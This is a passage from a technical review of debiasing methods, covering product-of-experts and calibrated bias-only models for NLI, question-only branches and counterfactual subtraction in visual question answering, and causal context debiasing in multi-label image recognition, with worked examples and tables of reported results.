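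Clark and colleagues built a dataset that deliberately breaks the assumption. They put one digit at the start of each MNLI hypothesis and another at the end. In 80% of the training pairs, the end digit was 0 and the first digit matched the label 90% of the time. In the remaining 20%, the end digit was 1 and the first digit was random. The bias-only model received only the first digit, so its best option was to give the matching label the same probability in every example, 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1/3, or about 0.79. The main model received both digits. Where the end digit was 1, it learned to offset the bias-only model's overconfidence and acquired a bias in the opposite direction, giving the label matching the first digit an average probability of 22.5% instead of the correct 33%.

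On test data with random digits, dividing out the bias raised accuracy from 63.2% to 71.9%, which closed a little over half of the gap to the 78.9% reached by a model trained on data without the bias. In a companion dataset with a single digit that was independent of everything else given the label, division raised accuracy from 69.4% to 76.3%, closing nearly three-quarters of the gap to 78.9%. In this test at least, breaking the independence assumption reduced the benefit without eliminating it.

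### Four ways to divide

The product of experts (PoE), which Clark and colleagues call "bias product", never carries out the division explicitly. During training it multiplies the two models' probabilities, p_M for the main model and p_B for the bias-only model, and rescales them:

p̂ = softmax(log p_M + log p_B).

Training applies the loss to p̂ and updates only the main model's parameters. Since the product has to fit P(Y | X), the main model minimizes the loss by outputting P(Y | X) / p_B. At test time, the main model is used without the bias-only model.

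Suppose there are two labels and the main model gives each a probability of 0.5. In ordinary training, the gradient with respect to its score for the correct label has size 0.5. Under PoE, the size is 0.05 if the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of 0.95, and 0.95 if the bias-only model gives that label a probability of 0.05. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples that the bias-only model gets confidently wrong, so Sanh and colleagues checked that MNLI contains enough of them.

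He et al. call their version DRiFt, for "debias by residual fitting". They add the two models' raw scores before converting them to probabilities, so the main model fits what the bias-only model leaves unexplained. Adding scores and then normalising gives the same result as multiplying probabilities, so PoE and DRiFt are mathematically the same. If their reported accuracies differ, the cause is presumably training details such as the number of epochs.

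He and colleagues tested DRiFt on HANS and measured F1, which combines the share of non-entailments a model finds with the share of its non-entailment predictions that are right. On the HANS pairs that only rearrange words, ordinary BERT scored 7.8. Dividing out hand-made overlap features raised this to 70.9, but dividing out a hypothesis-only model raised it to 79.8, even though that model never sees the premise and so cannot measure overlap. The overlap features did better on the other two kinds of HANS pair, as He and colleagues expected. A gain on HANS is therefore weak evidence that the bias-only model captured word overlap, particularly since Clark and colleagues saw large differences between runs of the same method.

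Inverse reweighting trains the main model by itself and multiplies each example's loss by 1 / p_B(y), where y is the correct label. An example to which the bias-only model gives 0.8 gets a weight of 1.25, and one to which it gives 0.2 gets a weight of 5. Labels then count in proportion to P(Y | X) / p_B, the quotient from the factorisation. The method makes a slightly different assumption about the data, namely that the bias feature is uninformative in general and predicts the label in the dataset only because of how people sampled it. Xiong and colleagues prove in an appendix that this assumption leads to the same formula.

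The exact weight matters, as shown by a cruder scheme that Clark and colleagues used as a baseline, which weights each example by 1 − p_B(y). They tested it on MNLI pairs whose first digit matched the label only 3% of the time, so the digit nearly ruled out one label and left the other two equally likely. Almost every training pair had a weight of about 0.5, and accuracy rose only from 68.1% to 70.4%, while PoE reached 77.3%. Inverse weights would restore the balance by giving most pairs a weight of about 2 and the 3% whose digit matched the label a weight of about 33, but weights that large can make training unstable.

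Learned-Mixin, also by Clark and colleagues, relaxes the assumption that the bias is equally reliable everywhere. It multiplies the bias-only model's log-probabilities by a factor g(x) ≥ 0, which the method learns along with the main model:

p̂ = softmax(log p_M + g(x) · log p_B).

With g = 1 this is PoE, and with g = 0 the bias-only model has no effect. On the dataset with two digits, g settled near 0 where the first digit was random and near 1.9 elsewhere, and accuracy was 75.8%, compared with 71.9% for PoE.

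But g can also shrink to 0 everywhere, which lets the main model learn the bias. This happened on Adversarial SQuAD, a set of questions about passages with an added misleading sentence. The average g was 0.13, and the F1 score (42.3) was no better than without debiasing (42.5). Clark and colleagues then added a penalty that favours large g, which raised the average g to 5.16 and F1 to 51.8, ahead of PoE's 47.2. However, 51.8 is an optimistic estimate, because they had no other data with the same shift and tuned the strength of the penalty on the test set.

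### What an overconfident bias-only model does

PoE, DRiFt and inverse reweighting use p_B as given, so its errors affect their results, whereas Learned-Mixin learns how much to rely on it. Suppose two labels are equally common, P(Y=1 | X) = 0.90, and an accurate p_B gives label 1 a probability of 0.80. The odds are 0.90/0.10 = 9 for the full input and 0.80/0.20 = 4 for the bias. Dividing gives 9/4 = 2.25, which is a probability of 0.69. The remaining signal still supports label 1, but less strongly than the full input does.

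If the bias-only model outputs 0.95 instead of 0.80, its odds are 19. The quotient is 9/19 = 0.47, a probability of 0.32, and the predicted label flips to 0. The bias-only model used the right features and favoured the right label, but its overconfidence was enough to cause the error.

An underconfident bias-only model also causes errors. Suppose P(Y=1 | X) is 0.70 and the true bias probability is again 0.80. Dividing out the true bias gives 0.37, so the signal favours label 0 and only the shortcut favoured label 1. If the bias-only model reports 0.60 instead, division gives 0.61, which still favours label 1 because some of the shortcut's effect remains.

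### Two theorems on calibration error

Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021) turned this into two theorems in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*. They keep the independence assumption and also assume that there are two equally common labels and that the main model learns the quotient perfectly.

The first theorem looks at all inputs to which the bias-only model gives the same probability l. Its calibration error on this set is the gap between l and the actual frequency of the label there. Debiasing performance is the share of the set on which the main model predicts the same label as P(Y | X_S). The theorem states that once the calibration error exceeds a threshold δ, debiasing performance declines as the error grows. (The proof establishes that it never improves, which is slightly weaker.)

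Two conditions determine whether the threshold is low enough to matter. One is how far the true bias probabilities vary within the set. The theorem requires them all to lie between l₀ − ε and l₀ + ε, for some l₀. The other is α, the certainty of the signal in the least certain case, or in symbols the minimum over X_S of max P(Y | X_S). If

α < 1/2 + ε / (2l₀(1 − l₀) + 2ε²),

then δ is less than 2ε. If α is larger, δ lies between C and C + 2ε, where, for l₀ above 0.5,

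C = l₀ − ε − (l₀ + ε) / [(l₀ + ε) + (1 − l₀ − ε) · α/(1 − α)].

C increases with α. For example, with l₀ = 0.8 and ε = 0.02, the low threshold applies only if α is below about 0.56. At α = 0.9, C is 0.44.

This is because a clear signal still leads to the right label when p_B is quite miscalibrated. If the signal is always at least 90% certain and the true bias probability is 0.8, then P(Y=1 | X) is either at least 0.97 or at most 0.31. Any p_B between these two values leads to the right label, including the 0.95 that caused the error in the example above. Xiong and colleagues argue that calibration matters most for language tasks because people often disagree about whether one sentence entails another.

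The second theorem concerns accuracy on data like the training data. Let Ŷ be the label that the best ordinary predictor would choose. The debiased model chooses a different label if and only if

p_B(Ŷ) > P(Ŷ | X).

In the example, the label flips at 0.95, which exceeds 0.90, but not at 0.80. An overconfident model flips the label more often, so calibrating it should also improve in-distribution accuracy, while calibrating an underconfident model should reduce it. Even a perfectly calibrated model will sometimes flip the label, whenever the bias alone supports the label more strongly than the full input does, so debiasing loses some in-distribution accuracy.

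### Calibrating the shallow model

Xiong and colleagues then added a calibration step between training the bias-only model and training the main model. Temperature scaling divides the bias-only model's raw scores by a single number, which changes its confidence but never its predicted label. Dirichlet calibration applies a learned linear map to the log-probabilities and can change the predicted label.

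They measured the result by classwise expected calibration error, which sorts the predictions for each label by probability, compares each group's average probability with the observed frequency, and averages the gaps. Utama and colleagues' recipe, a copy of BERT trained on 2,000 MNLI pairs, gave these results with PoE:

| Bias-only model | Classwise calibration error (%) | MNLI accuracy | HANS accuracy |
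|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | – | 84.2% | 61.2% |
| Shallow, uncalibrated | 7.41 | 80.7% | 69.0% |
| Shallow, temperature scaling | 3.07 | 82.1% | 69.9% |
| Shallow, Dirichlet calibration | 1.45 | 82.3% | 70.7% |

Calibration recovered almost half of the accuracy that PoE had lost on MNLI, a large gain compared with the variation between runs (standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.3 points). The extra 1.7 points on HANS are less certain. The standard deviation over five runs was 2.4 points without calibration and 1.0 with it, and Xiong and colleagues used an earlier checkpoint for the calibrated runs because they had noticed that these converged faster on the challenge set. HANS accuracy did rise in all twelve comparisons that used PoE, DRiFt or inverse reweighting, across both calibration methods and whether the bias-only model was the shallow model or used hand-made overlap features. This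 is some evidence that the effect is real, though the comparisons are not independent because they share bias-only models.

For the shallow model, better calibration is also a credible explanation of the gain, because Dirichlet calibration barely changed that model's accuracy (63.2% before, 63.4% after). For the overlap features, however, Dirichlet calibration raised the bias-only model's accuracy from 54.8% to 69.9%, so the main model's rise on HANS from 68.1% to 70.7% may come from more accurate predictions as well as better-calibrated confidence.

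The overconfident shallow model that Utama and colleagues preferred probably helped because it avoided underconfidence, so their preference need not contradict these results. They compared it with an early checkpoint whose probabilities were nearly uniform, and dividing by a nearly uniform distribution changes almost nothing. To recover the lost MNLI accuracy, they used a method similar to temperature scaling, gradually flattening the shallow model's probabilities during training by raising them to a power that fell from 1 to 0.8. With PoE, this raised MNLI accuracy by 1.2 points but lowered HANS accuracy from 68.5% to 66.8%. Unlike calibration, which fits the correction to the data, this schedule is the same however overconfident the model is.

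The results also matched the second theorem's prediction about underconfidence. The hypothesis-only model was underconfident, and calibrating it slightly lowered the main model's MNLI accuracy under PoE, from 83.2% to 82.7% with the Dirichlet method. In FEVER, the task is to check a claim against evidence, and the bias-only model sees only the claim. Dirichlet calibration with PoE raised FEVER accuracy from 62.0% to 65.9% on one test set without the claim bias and from 65.9% to 69.1% on another.

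### Where calibration does not help

Learned-Mixin is the main exception. With the overlap features as the bias-only model, its HANS accuracy fell from 65.5% to 63.2% after temperature scaling and to 62.7% after Dirichlet calibration, not far above ERM's 61.2%. Xiong and colleagues point out that their theorems do not cover Learned-Mixin, because with its learned factor g(x) the best main model is no longer the quotient P(Y | X) / p_B. Multiplying the bias-only model's log-probabilities by g(x) is temperature scaling with T = 1/g(x), chosen separately for each input, so the method can undo or exaggerate calibration's effect on that model's confidence.

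Calibration gave inconsistent gains on images. Xiong and colleagues trained classifiers on nine broad ImageNet categories, with a bias-only network that sees only small patches and so tends to rely on texture. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that standard networks misclassify, PoE scored 31.8% without calibration, 31.9% with temperature scaling and 30.5% with the Dirichlet method. DRiFt gained about half a point from either calibration method. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the signal is more certain in photographs, since people rarely disagree about whether an animal is a bird. This explanation fits the first theorem, but it remains a conjecture because they did not measure α.

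More fundamentally, calibration changes only a model's probabilities, not which features they depend on. A model that gives each of the three MNLI labels a probability of one third is perfectly calibrated, and dividing by its output changes nothing. At the other extreme, a model that has learned the whole task can also be perfectly calibrated. If it reports 0.90 where P(Y=1 | X) is 0.90, division leaves 0.50, and the main model has nothing to learn. A bias-only model can therefore have low calibration error even if it has missed the bias entirely or absorbed all of the signal.

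Real bias-only models fall somewhere in between. He et al. tried one that sees the words of both sentences but not their order. It reached 66.1% accuracy on MNLI, though they caution that part of this accuracy is legitimate, since the words in a sentence narrow down what it can mean. Dividing out this model's predictions lowered BERT's MNLI accuracy only slightly, from 84.5% to 82.1%. An older main model that also ignores word order dropped from 72.2% to 56.3%, because the bias-only model already captured most of what the main model could learn.

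Sanh and colleagues produced the clearest failure by making the bias-only model larger. As it grew from 4.4 million parameters, the main model at first did better on HANS non-entailments and slightly worse on MNLI. With a bias-only model of 41.4 million parameters, the main model classified 97% of HANS non-entailments correctly, but only 3% of the entailments and 28% of MNLI pairs, the last of which is worse than guessing. Sanh and colleagues explain that the larger model was confidently right on so many training pairs that the main model learned mostly from the few that the larger model got wrong. Calibration might have reduced the damage, since part of the problem was confidence, but it could not have restored the signal that the larger model had learned along with the bias.

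## Question-only and image-only branches in visual question answering

Visual question answering (VQA) models usually pick an answer from a fixed list of about 3,000. A branch that receives only the question serves the same purpose as a hypothesis-only model in NLI. Without the image, it can learn only which answers tend to go with which words.

A model can often answer correctly from the question alone. *Counterfactual VQA* (Niu, Tang et al., 2020) reports that in the first version of the standard VQA dataset, "tennis" is the right answer to about 40% of questions about sports, and "yes" to about 90% of questions that begin "Do you see a". The second version, VQA v2, pairs each question with two similar images that have different answers. *RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette et al., 2019) reports that a question-only model still gets about 44% of VQA v2 right.

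### VQA-CP, a test with changed answers

Agrawal and colleagues built VQA-CP ("changing priors") in 2018 to penalise such guessing. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) explains that the dataset reuses the examples of VQA v2 and sorts the questions into 65 types by their first few words. Examples with the same type and answer form a cluster, and each cluster goes at random to the training set or the test set. The common answers to a type of question therefore differ between the two sets. Most answers to "Is this person skiing?" are "yes" in the training set and "no" in the test set.

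UpDn, a popular VQA model that weights the objects in an image by their relevance to the question, scores 63.48% on VQA v2 but only 39.74% on VQA-CP v2. Like the language models above, UpDn and its contemporaries are far smaller than current systems.

### RUBi: a mask computed from the question

RUBi ("reducing unimodal biases") attaches a question-only branch to a VQA model during training. The main model gives each possible answer a raw score. The branch computes a mask from the question, with one number between 0 and 1 for each answer, and RUBi multiplies the scores by the mask before computing the loss.

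Take "Is this person skiing?" with invented numbers. Suppose that the main model gives "yes" and "no" a score of 2 each, so both have a probability of 0.5 and the loss is 0.69 whichever is correct. The branch has learned that the answer is usually "yes" and outputs a mask of 0.9 for "yes" and 0.1 for "no". The scores become 1.8 and 0.2, and the probabilities 0.83 and 0.17. A photograph of a skier now has a loss of 0.18, while a photograph of somebody who is not skiing has a loss of 1.78. The main model learns mostly from the second photograph, where the question alone leads to the wrong answer. (The mask has this effect only while the scores are positive, since multiplying a negative score by 0.1 raises it.)

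A second loss trains the branch to predict the answer by itself. This loss does not update the question encoder, which the branch shares with the main model, so that the encoder doesn't learn the bias from it. After training, Cadene and colleagues discard the branch and use the main model's scores.

On the skiing question, Cadene and colleagues' ordinary model answers "yes" to almost every test image, while the RUBi model answers "no" to 80% of them. The RUBi model may be using visual evidence of skis, or it may just be more likely to answer "no". Cadene and colleagues favour the first explanation, but their comparison with human attention maps offers little support for it. With RUBi, the correlation between the regions the model used and those that people found relevant rose only from 0.431 to 0.443 for their model and fell from 0.449 to 0.446 for UpDn, compared with 0.623 for humans.

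It is also unclear how much the proxy's accuracy matters. The second loss trains the branch to predict answers itself. Removing it lowered RUBi's accuracy on VQA-CP v2 only from 47.11% to 46.11% with Cadene and colleagues' own model, but from 44.23% to 39.47% with UpDn, which eliminated the entire gain.

### Counterfactual VQA: subtracting the question's direct effect

Niu and colleagues object that a question also contains legitimate information. A model should use the words "What color" to infer that the answer is a color, even if it should not habitually answer "yellow" for bananas. They therefore keep the question-only branch at test time and subtract its effect.

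In their causal graph, the question Q and the image V each affect the answer A directly, and together they affect it through K, the knowledge that comes from combining them. Language bias is the direct path from Q to A. The question-only branch therefore stands in for an unwanted path rather than a hidden common cause, so there is no confounder to average over.

Write Z(q, v, k) for the score of an answer given a particular question, image and combined knowledge, and mark an input with an asterisk if the model does not receive it. The total effect of question and image is

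TE = Z(q, v, k) − Z(q\*, v\*, k\*).

The natural direct effect is what the question achieves alone:

NDE = Z(q, v\*, k\*) − Z(q\*, v\*, k\*).

Subtracting the second from the first leaves the total indirect effect,

TIE = TE − NDE = Z(q, v, k) − Z(q, v\*, k\*),

and the method chooses the answer for which this is largest.

Three networks supply the scores: z_q from the question, z_v from the image and z_k from both. In the more accurate of two versions, Z is log σ(z_q + z_v + z_k), where σ is the sigmoid function. A network can't process a missing input, so a learned constant c, the same for every answer, replaces z_v and z_k in the subtracted term:

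TIE = log σ(z_q + z_v + z_k) − log σ(z_q + 2c).

Suppose the photograph for "Is this person skiing?" shows somebody in ski boots but without skis. Let z_q be 2 for "yes" and −1 for "no", let z_k be 0 for "yes" and 1.5 for "no", and set z_v and c to 0. The full scores are −0.13 for "yes" and −0.47 for "no", so an ordinary model would answer "yes". The question-only scores are −0.13 for "yes" and −1.31 for "no". Subtracting them from the full scores leaves 0 for "yes" and 0.84 for "no", so the answer becomes "no", which is correct.

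The same formula has an unwanted effect when the image supports both answers equally. With z_k at 0.5 for each, the result is 0.05 for "yes" and 0.34 for "no". Because log σ levels off, visual evidence adds little to the score of an answer that the question already makes likely. Whenever the visual evidence is balanced and stronger than the constant, the subtraction therefore favours the answer that was rarer in training, which is usually the correct one on VQA-CP.

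These are the published accuracies. S-MRL is Cadene and colleagues' baseline model. The VQA v2 column shows accuracy after retraining each method on VQA v2.

| Base model and method | VQA-CP v2, all | Yes/no | Number | Other | VQA v2, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-MRL | 38.46% | 42.85% | 12.81% | 43.20% | 63.10% |
| S-MRL + RUBi | 47.11% | 68.65% | 20.28% | 43.18% | 61.16% |
| S-MRL + counterfactual VQA | 55.05% | 90.61% | 21.50% | 45.61% | 60.94% |
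| UpDn | 39.74% | 42.27% | 11.93% | 46.05% | 63.48% |
| UpDn + RUBi | 44.23% | 67.05% | 17.48% | 39.61% | – |
| UpDn + counterfactual VQA | 53.55% | 91.15% | 13.03% | 44.97% | 63.54% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from yes/no questions. On "other" questions, which have many plausible answers, RUBi gained nothing on S-MRL and lost more than six points on UpDn.

Niu and colleagues show that RUBi fits their framework as a version that computes a different indirect effect, with the question absent. RUBi's accuracy rose from 47.11% to 54.69% when they kept its branch at test time and scored each answer by (z_k − c) · σ(z_q). The causal reading does not settle what a model would answer if it received no input. Niu and colleagues assume that it would guess uniformly. When they used the training set's answer frequencies instead, accuracy on S-MRL dropped from 55.05% to 38.06%, slightly below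 the baseline. The uniform assumption is supported mainly by the accuracy it produces, because nobody can observe the answer to an absent question.

The image-only branch contributes very little. Removing it left UpDn's accuracy at 53.55% and lowered S-MRL's from 55.05% to 54.52%. This is unsurprising, because an image without a question provides little information about the answer.

### Shortcuts that need a word and an object

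A question-only branch gives the same output for a question whatever the image, so it cannot learn to answer "tennis" to "What sport is this?" only when the image contains a racket. An image-only branch gives the same output for every question about an image. Adding the two branches' scores could capture part of the racket shortcut, since the question suggests sports and the racket suggests tennis, but not a case where the same object suggests different answers to different questions. In any case, Counterfactual VQA subtracts only the question's effect.

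Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, measured how common these cross-modal shortcuts are. They recorded which words, detected objects and answers occurred in each VQA v2 training example, and searched for combinations of words and objects that predicted an answer. They kept rules that matched at least about eight examples and were right at least 30% of the time. This left about 1.12 million rules, roughly 90% of which combined words with objects. One rule predicts "tennis" when the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket. It was right for 98% of the 667 training examples it matched, but it fails when the question is which sport people could play on the field behind the tennis player, and the answer is soccer.

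VQA-CounterExamples (VQA-CE) tests models on these failures, the 63,298 VQA v2 validation examples for which every matching rule gives the wrong answer. For another 147,681 "easy" examples, at least one rule is right. Unlike VQA-CP, the test doesn't require a new training set. UpDn scored 76.69% on the easy examples and 33.91% on the counterexamples. Some of that gap may be due to difficulty rather than shortcuts, because the counterexamples include fewer yes/no questions.

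Comparing the rules with the models' answers gives more direct evidence. For questions containing "what", "this" and "sport" about images with a skateboard, the rule's answer is "skateboarding". UpDn gave that answer on all 31 validation examples, including the four where it was wrong. The question-only model never gave it and mostly answered "baseball". UpDn may not have used the rule to reach its answers, but a question-only branch could not have represented this behaviour.

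Dancette and colleagues also retrained several debiasing methods on VQA v2, all with UpDn as the main model:

| Method | All of VQA v2 | Counterexamples | Easy | VQA-CP v2 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.52% | 33.91% | 76.69% | 39.74% |
| RUBi | 61.88% | 32.25% | 75.03% | 44.23% |
| Learned-Mixin with penalty | 61.15% | 34.26% | 73.12% | 52.05% |
| LfF | 63.57% | 34.27% | 76.60% | 39.49% |

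RUBi did worse on the counterexamples than a model with no debiasing. Learned-Mixin, which also uses a question-based proxy, gained 12 points on VQA-CP but only a third of a point on the counterexamples, and it lost far more than that on the easy examples. LfF's biased model takes both the question and the image, so it could in principle learn cross-modal shortcuts, but its gain was just as small. RUBi's accuracy on VQA-CP varied by about half a point between runs, so differences of this size may be noise.

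### GenB: a proxy that imitates the main model

Cho, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Generative Bias for Robust Visual Question Answering*, respond to the limits of single-input branches by learning the bias from the main model itself. Their bias model, GenB, has the same architecture as the main model and receives the real question, but a generator network supplies artificial image features made from random noise. Three losses train it:

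- a classification loss rewards the correct answer;
- an adversarial loss rewards answers that a second network, the discriminator, cannot tell from the main model's;
- a distillation loss penalises the difference between GenB's answer probabilities and the main model's for the same question.

The main model trains at the same time. Its label for the correct answer is 2σ(−2y_b), capped at 1, where y_b is GenB's raw score for that answer, so the label shrinks as y_b rises above 0. For an image of a skier and the question "Is this person skiing?", a score of 0 for "yes" leaves the label at 1, a score of 1 lowers it to 0.24, and a score of 2 lowers it to 0.04. The label for "no" stays at 0, so on a strongly biased example the main model learns to give both answers a low score.

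GenB only partly answers Dancette and colleagues' objection. It trains on noise unconnected with the real image, so it can learn how the main model's answers to a question vary, but not which image leads to which answer. Cho and colleagues give GenB the real image when they use it to debias the main model, because this worked better. But GenB has never trained on real image features, and they describe its attention to those features as random, so nothing ensures that the result represents objects such as rackets and skateboards.

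On VQA-CP v2, GenB raised UpDn's accuracy from 39.94% to 59.15%. A plain question-only branch with the same new labels reached 56.68%, so the generator and its imitation of the main model account for about 2.5 points of the 19-point gain. An image-only branch reached 41.03%. How the proxy was used mattered more than how it was built, since GenB combined with RUBi's mask scored 30.77%, lower than UpDn without debiasing.

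With LXMERT, a model pretrained on images and text, GenB reached 71.16%, compared with 69.75% reported for D-VQA. On UpDn, D-VQA scored higher than GenB, at 61.91%. Cho and colleagues treat D-VQA separately because it is one of the methods that change the training distribution, which they consider contrary to the purpose of VQA-CP. D-VQA does this by pairing questions with other images.

In Cho and colleagues' comparison, GenB had the highest accuracy on the VQA-CE counterexamples, at 34.80%, only 0.89 points above UpDn. It was less accurate than UpDn on the easy examples (68.15% versus 76.69%) and on all of VQA v2 (57.87% versus 63.52%). The shrunken labels are a plausible cause of both drops.

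The result on GQA-OOD, which separates questions with rare answers from questions with common ones, is more encouraging. GenB raised UpDn's accuracy from 42.13% to 45.63% on the rare answers and from 49.16% to 51.76% on the common ones. If GenB had only made the model favor rare answers, accuracy on the common ones would have fallen.

### Does a gain on VQA-CP mean less bias?

Teney and colleagues argue that many gains on VQA-CP come from how the dataset was built. For each type of question, the most common answers in training tend to be the rarest in the test set and vice versa, so a method can score well by reversing what it learned. VQA-CP also has no official validation set, and most researchers chose their settings on the test set. Choosing settings this way favors such reversals, even unintended ones.

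Teney and colleagues tested this with deliberately useless methods. One ignores the image and guesses answers at random, in inverse proportion to how often they appear in training for that type of question. Another runs UpDn and discards its top answer. A third, closer to a real method, pairs each question with a random image from the same batch and penalises the model for still giving the correct answer. They also held out 8,000 training examples to measure how much accuracy each method loses when the answers keep their training distribution.

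| Method | Test, yes/no | Test, number | Test, other | Test, all | Held-out training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 42.98% | 12.18% | 43.95% | 38.82% | 64.73% |
| Inverted random guessing | 83.25% | 49.30% | 0.02% | 31.81% | 24.35% |
| UpDn without its top answer | 82.44% | 27.63% | 22.26% | 40.61% | 30.90% |
| UpDn with random-image penalty | 83.89% | 41.60% | 44.20% | 55.37% | 54.24% |

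Inverted guessing beat RUBi by more than 14 points on yes/no questions. Counterfactual VQA scored even higher, at 91%, but this does not prove that it uses the image. A model that ignored the image could presumably also beat inverted guessing by always choosing the rarer answer instead of guessing at random.

Retraining on VQA v2, the usual check on ordinary accuracy, understates the loss. VQA v2 has balanced answers, so there is little imbalance to reverse. The random-image penalty lowered accuracy by only 2.7 points there, compared with 10.5 on the held-out training data. A weaker penalty raised accuracy on "other" questions from 43.95% to 45.99% and lowered it by about two points on the held-out ones. Teney and colleagues take this as a sign of some real improvement. They recommend testing the same trained model on both kinds of data and concentrating on "other" questions.

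Niu and colleagues adopted the held-out test in their supplementary results and found the same trade-off. The version of counterfactual VQA with the best test accuracy, 55.05%, had the worst held-out accuracy, 57.86%. The version with the lowest test accuracy, 49.74%, had a held-out accuracy of 65.47%.

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, argue instead that methods gain on VQA-CP by fitting the training data less well. They studied HINT and SCR, which have no question-only branch but use human annotations to train a model to rely on relevant parts of the image. HINT raised UpDn's accuracy from 40.1% to 48.2%, and SCR raised it to 49.1%. HINT still reached 48.0% when directed to irrelevant regions and 48.1% with random regions. SCR's results varied just as little, and none of the differences between relevant, irrelevant and random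 regions was statistically significant. In every case, accuracy on the training set fell by at least eight points.

Shrestha and colleagues then stopped using image regions and added a loss that trains the model to give every possible answer a score of zero. Applying this loss to a fixed 1% of the training examples raised accuracy to 48.9%. RUBi, which uses a question-only branch, reached only 44.23% on the same base model, UpDn, so the branch helped less than a penalty that contains no information about the bias. However, Counterfactual VQA and GenB scored higher than the penalty, and Shrestha and colleagues did not test methods with branches, so their explanation may not cover all of the gains.

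Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, defend the approach behind HINT and SCR. They point out that the image features in large VQA datasets often lack the information a question asks about, so researchers have trained and tested these methods on largely inaccurate data. They found the methods much more effective under corrected conditions. Inaccurate features could also explain why random regions worked as well as relevant ones, because directing a model to the right region helps little if the features there don't describe the object. This defence of the annotation-based methods does not affect Teney and colleagues' criticism, since guessing from inverted frequencies needs no image features.

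## Early or compressed features treated as confounders

A question-only branch represents the bias by the answers it predicts. Other methods take feature vectors from a biased network, either early in training or after heavy compression, and treat them as values of the confounder C. They can then apply causal inference formulas such as backdoor adjustment. But these formulas are exact only for the real confounder, which is unrecorded in most of this work.

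### Context from the first epochs

A multi-label classifier has to identify every object in a photograph, which is easier when certain objects usually appear together. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Contextual Debiasing for Visual Recognition With Causal Mechanisms*, call reliance on these co-occurrences contextual bias. They argue that this bias is hard to remove because a representation of the context is hard to obtain. Their method, Causal Context Debiasing (CCD), derives this representation from the start of training, when a network has mostly learned simple patterns.

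Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multi-Label Image Classification With Deep Learning*, describe how it works. CCD first averages the early features for each label. For a given image, it then weights these averages by the labels' probabilities, which produces a vector for the image's context:

b = Σ_k p_k · μ_k,

where μ_k is the early average for label k and p_k is the probability of that label. CCD then subtracts a prediction based on the context alone from the ordinary prediction. The difference is the total direct effect (TDE):

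TDE = P(Y | X = x, B = b) − P(Y | X = x₀, B = b).

Here x₀ means that the object's own features have no influence on the prediction. Some invented probabilities for the label "skateboard" show what the subtraction does:

| Photograph | Object and context | Context alone | TDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred skateboard under a rider | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Pedestrian in a skate park, no skateboard | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
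| Skateboard on an empty floor | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Ironing board in a laundry room | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

The ordinary predictions rank the pedestrian above the skateboard on the empty floor. The TDE corrects this but ranks the ironing board above the blurred skateboard, which was recognisable mainly from its rider.

It is unclear what should determine when "early" ends. The example commands for the official code apparently stop at epoch 5 for the image network ResNet-101 and epoch 2 for another, Swin-B. These numbers don't follow from the causal graph, which has no variable for training time. Since they differ between networks, somebody probably chose them by experiment. An average taken too early could miss the context, and one taken too late would also encode much of the object.

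The causal role of the averages is unclear too. Zhu and colleagues call them contextual confounders but call the vector b a mediator, a variable on the path from cause to effect. Removing a confounder's influence corrects an estimate, whereas removing a mediator's influence discards part of a real effect. (CCD deals with confounding in a separate step, using a rearranged backdoor formula that avoids listing the confounder's values.)

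*Counterfactual Reasoning for Multi-Label Image Classification via Patching-Based Training* (2024) also uses the TDE but treats the co-occurring objects themselves as the mediator. It divides the image into patches and finds the patch that contains the target object. Because the subtraction in the TDE often produces negative values, it replaces the second term with the probability of the target when the co-occurring objects are masked.

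### The case for keeping some context

People often use context to identify objects. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a board in a snowy scene is probably a snowboard, and one in a street is probably a skateboard. *Should Bias be Eliminated?* (2025) gives a similar example, in which the background helps people guess whether a blurry animal is a cow or a camel. Even *Don’t Judge an Object by Its Context*, which aims to make models less dependent on context, acknowledges that co-occurring objects often improve accuracy.

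Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024) raise this objection against CCD specifically in *In Pursuit of Causal Label Correlations for Multi-label Image Recognition*. They argue that CCD may discard evidence needed to recognise obscure objects, and that this lowers accuracy for common objects in common settings. Their own method is designed to keep useful correlations, such as the one between people and clothes, and suppress misleading ones, such as the one between people and cats.

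They compared the methods on COCO-Stuff, a set of photographs with 171 classes. In the "exclusive" test, an object appears without the things it appeared with in training, and in the "co-occurring" test it appears with them. They measured mean average precision (mAP), which is high if images that contain an object rank above images that don't.

| Method | Exclusive | Co-occurring | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
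| Ordinary training | 21.9 | 65.5 | 55.0 |
| CCD | 23.8 | 65.3 | 55.9 |
| Separating object and context features | 28.8 | 66.0 | – |
| Chen and colleagues | 29.7 | 69.6 | 60.6 |

CCD gained 1.9 points when objects appeared without their usual companions and lost 0.2 when the companions were present. The loss is consistent with the objection, but it is too small to count for much. The method in the third row, from *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, is also designed to reduce dependence on context, and it did slightly better than ordinary training even when the context was present. If removing context hurt performance, the drop should have appeared on MS-COCO, where the training and test photographs came from the same source, but CCD reached 84.0 there, compared with 79.1 for an ordinary ResNet-101.

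CCD's gains under changed conditions are also modest. On DeepFashion, a set of clothing photographs, its recall on exclusive images was 11.5%, the same as with ordinary training. When Chen and colleagues trained on MS-COCO and tested on another dataset, NUS-WIDE, CCD raised mAP from 81.1 to 81.9.

### Dictionaries of clustered features

The confounder dictionary in Visual Commonsense R-CNN is based on object categories, so a surfboard could be a confounder for a person. Chen and colleagues argue that the true confounder in a photograph of a person with a surfboard is the beach, which has no label. They therefore train an ordinary classifier, collect its features at every location in every training image, and group these features into 80 clusters without using labels. The cluster centres become the dictionary.

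The adjusted probability of a label is then an average over the entries c, weighted by their frequencies P(c). To avoid running the full calculation for each entry, Chen and colleagues move the average inside the sigmoid function σ, which turns a score f into a probability:

Σ_c σ(f(x, c)) · P(c) ≈ σ(Σ_c f(x, c) · P(c)).

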